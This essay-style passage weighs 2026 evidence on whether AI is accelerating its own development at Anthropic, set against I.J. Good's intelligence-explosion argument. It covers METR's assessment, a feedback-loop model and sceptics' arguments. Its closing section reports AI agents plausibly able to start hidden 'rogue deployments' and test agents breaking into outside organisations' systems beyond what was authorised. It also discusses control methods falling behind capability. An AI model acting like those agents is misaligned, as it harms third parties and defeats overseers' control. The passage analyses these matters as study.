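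The machines were mostly assisting people. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remained in control, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. By Anthropic's own index, published in September, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year.

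That extrapolation needs some caution. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the share, which rose from 1 to 26 per cent in six months, cannot keep multiplying at that rate because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. The work that people still lead may also be the hardest to hand over. In a different comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025. That improvement still leaves it well short of Good's ultraintelligent machine, which would far surpass everybody.

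Anthropic had been more cautious about the overall pace. In its public risk report of August 2026, it acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the company was less certain in the private version. It thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version.

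Later figures from Anthropic were at least 1.5 with Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 with Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's 1.9 is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. So the estimates disagree less than they seem to, and most fall between 1.5 and 2. Separately, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low, but thought they had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

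### Evidence that readers cannot check

METR submitted a report of about a hundred pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish said Anthropic did this because the material was commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check.

Good's law, that what is not checked is wrong, would be too harsh here. METR saw the evidence, took no payment, and was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had cut material. But readers have to rely on METR's judgement, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within its team. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors might like to hear that its models were improving quickly. But the same finding also gives governments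 a reason to regulate the company, so Anthropic did not stand only to gain from it.

The most dramatic numbers are the least reliable. In informal October polls, staff who used the newest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them, though they believed the tools had saved them time.

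Anthropic's engineers had earlier reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, and that claim met similar doubts. Redwood Research argued in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that, taken literally, it would mean the company valued the AI as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood thought that very unlikely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

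Suppose, however, that the twelvefold figure were right. It would still be compatible with a pace that had only doubled. If half of the time needed for an advance goes on work that AI speeds up 12 times, and the other half on waiting for experiments to run, the total falls from 1 to

0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54

and progress is 1.85 times as fast. On this reading, Anthropic has already had nearly all the benefit it can get, because even infinitely fast staff would only double the pace. METR found no significant bottleneck of this kind that would hold up progress in the next twelve months. But it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident in the result, and Anthropic removed the analysis, so nobody outside can weigh it.

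### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Good's fourth step requires each improvement to make the next one come faster or larger. A single doubling of the pace of research is not yet an intelligence explosion, because if research then stays at the new speed, the machines improve steadily, as in the case of equal gains.

Cunningham and colleagues, who are economists and AI researchers, tried to find out which case applies. They quote Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow and reply that it may not, because ideas can become harder to find or some necessary input can run short. The lead author works at METR, so the paper and the Anthropic assessment are not fully independent.

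Their model has a simple loop. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers to find still better algorithms. They measure the quality of algorithms by *algorithmic efficiency*, meaning how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of ability. By one measure, this improved 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

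1. How much algorithmic efficiency grows when research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues put this at 1.
2. How much capability grows with algorithmic efficiency. They estimate 6.5 on a logarithmic scale, which means that doubling the efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. How much research effort grows when capability grows by one point on the index.

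If the product is above 1, the loop keeps accelerating without more staff or computing power. The third number therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

Nobody has measured the third number properly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If research productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's engineers reported for Mythos Preview, it rose by about 9 per cent per point. That is below the threshold, even though Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold figure was too generous.

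At 9 per cent per point, the product is 0.56, so an algorithmic gain of 1 per cent eventually leads to another gain of 0.56 per cent after one pass round the loop, then one of 0.32 per cent after a second, and so on. The total approaches a limit, as it did in the discussion of the 1965 argument. The table repeats the calculation for other increases in productivity over the same 16 points.

| Increase in research productivity | Each gain as a fraction of the one before | Eventual total from a gain of 1 per cent |
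|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 1.2 per cent |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 1.4 per cent |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 2.3 per cent |
| 12 times | 1.01 | No limit |

The first two rows show the range that technical workers reported in a 2026 METR survey. An intelligence explosion would need something close to the last row.

This also explains how METR could find a doubling when the loop is too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues hold staff and computing power fixed, whereas Anthropic was adding both. If progress is already being driven by other causes, adding a loop with a strength of 0.56 eventually multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, and then holds it there. The measured 1.9 is therefore about what one would expect from a strong loop that is still below the self-sustaining threshold.

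But the strength of the loop may be rising. Cunningham and colleagues thought so because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 had. The October polls also suggest a rise, since staff reported twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A true doubling of research productivity would pass the threshold if the newer model was less than 4.5 points ahead on the index. However, METR considered these polls very weak evidence, and research needs more than people's own work.

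A year at twice the old pace carries little weight of evidence, in Good's sense, for an explosion over a single step up, because either would produce it. The next year or two should be more informative, since a single step becomes more likely if the pace stays near double, and an explosion becomes more likely if it rises to four and then eight times the old pace.

Passing the threshold might also bring only a short burst of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that runs at 50 per cent of its greatest possible efficiency, which can at most double. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* describes an internal test in which each new Claude model tries to make training code run faster. The best result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. After such a large gain, the code may have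 little room left to improve, and progress would then depend on parts of the work that AI has not yet sped up.

### The sceptics' best case

METR's figure is for "well-specified" tasks, which a program or another model can score. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration may not extend to messier tasks that are harder to define. Anthropic's pace in the years before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later pace look fast.

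Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* adds two doubts about Mythos Preview, which caused a large jump in the scores. Anthropic may work harder on the tests it uses internally than on those outsiders run. The model may also belong to a new, larger class, in which case the jump came from an increase in size that the company cannot repeat every few months. METR's finding about computing power partly answers the second doubt, but an outsider cannot answer the first.

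Ramez Naam's argument about the stock of existing tools applies here too. Claude can write code quickly, but testing an idea still takes chips and electricity. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training of its models. Local opposition in America stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues also cite research on industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort.

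Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, makes a broader case with his colleague Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI methods may improve quickly, but argue that useful products take longer and that organisations take longer still to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. The economy so far fits their argument. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

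This is a strong case against a sudden transformation of the world, but a weaker one against an explosion in the sense Good needed. Cunningham and colleagues show that the loop can run entirely on the narrow abilities AI research requires. Machines could become much better at designing machines while most firms noticed very little. How soon this would affect everyone else depends on whether the narrow abilities lead to broader ones, which their model leaves open.

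The recent forecasting record should also make sceptics careful. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate of the increase over the old pace was at least three times the increase Greenblatt had expected.

### Docility in 2026

Good's proviso requires a machine that accepts control and can explain how to control it. The evidence in 2026 on whether machines would accept control was discouraging, though none of it involved an ultraintelligent machine.

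Early in 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks by themselves, plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" inside these companies. A rogue deployment is a group of agents running without anybody's knowledge. METR was describing a small-scale possibility, not a takeover.

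Then several models went beyond what people had authorized. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR published a brief investigation of how the agents had reasoned and worked together. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into outside organizations during badly configured tests.

These tests asked the models to attack computer systems, so the incidents are weaker evidence about models doing office work. They resemble Good's 1970 scenario in one respect, because the models went beyond their limits while doing a task people had given them. But Good imagined a machine that had already replaced the people in charge of the switch, while in 2026 the companies could still stop their agents once they noticed the problem.

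The second requirement is now part of OpenAI's plans. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that can make progress on "deep learning and alignment". *Alignment* means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, so OpenAI would be asking machines for help in controlling machines, as Good proposed.

The evidence on research speed suggests a difficulty with this plan. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where answers are easy to check, and METR found the doubling on such tasks. Methods of control are often much harder to check, which was already a weakness of Good's proviso. AI may therefore speed up its own improvement more than it speeds up the work of controlling it.

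Suppose that at the old pace dangerous machines were ten years away and adequate methods of control were eight years away, so the methods would arrive two years early. If AI doubles the pace of work on the machines but speeds up work on control by only a fifth, the machines arrive after five years and the methods after six years and eight months. The methods are then twenty months late, even though the machines are no less docile than before and AI did help with control.

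Slower development would ease this problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for it in September 2026, while METR was working inside the company. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him and that President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia did not. Earlier that year, Anthropic had said it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because stopping alone would only change who was ahead.

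That is close to the reason Good gave in 1998 for thinking that people could not prevent a takeover, except that the competitors are companies as well as countries. Competition also makes an agreement to slow down harder to verify. METR showed that outsiders can gain access to a company and estimate how fast it is progressing. But Anthropic withheld much of the evidence, partly because its rivals could have used it, and those rivals would want to see such evidence before agreeing to slow down.
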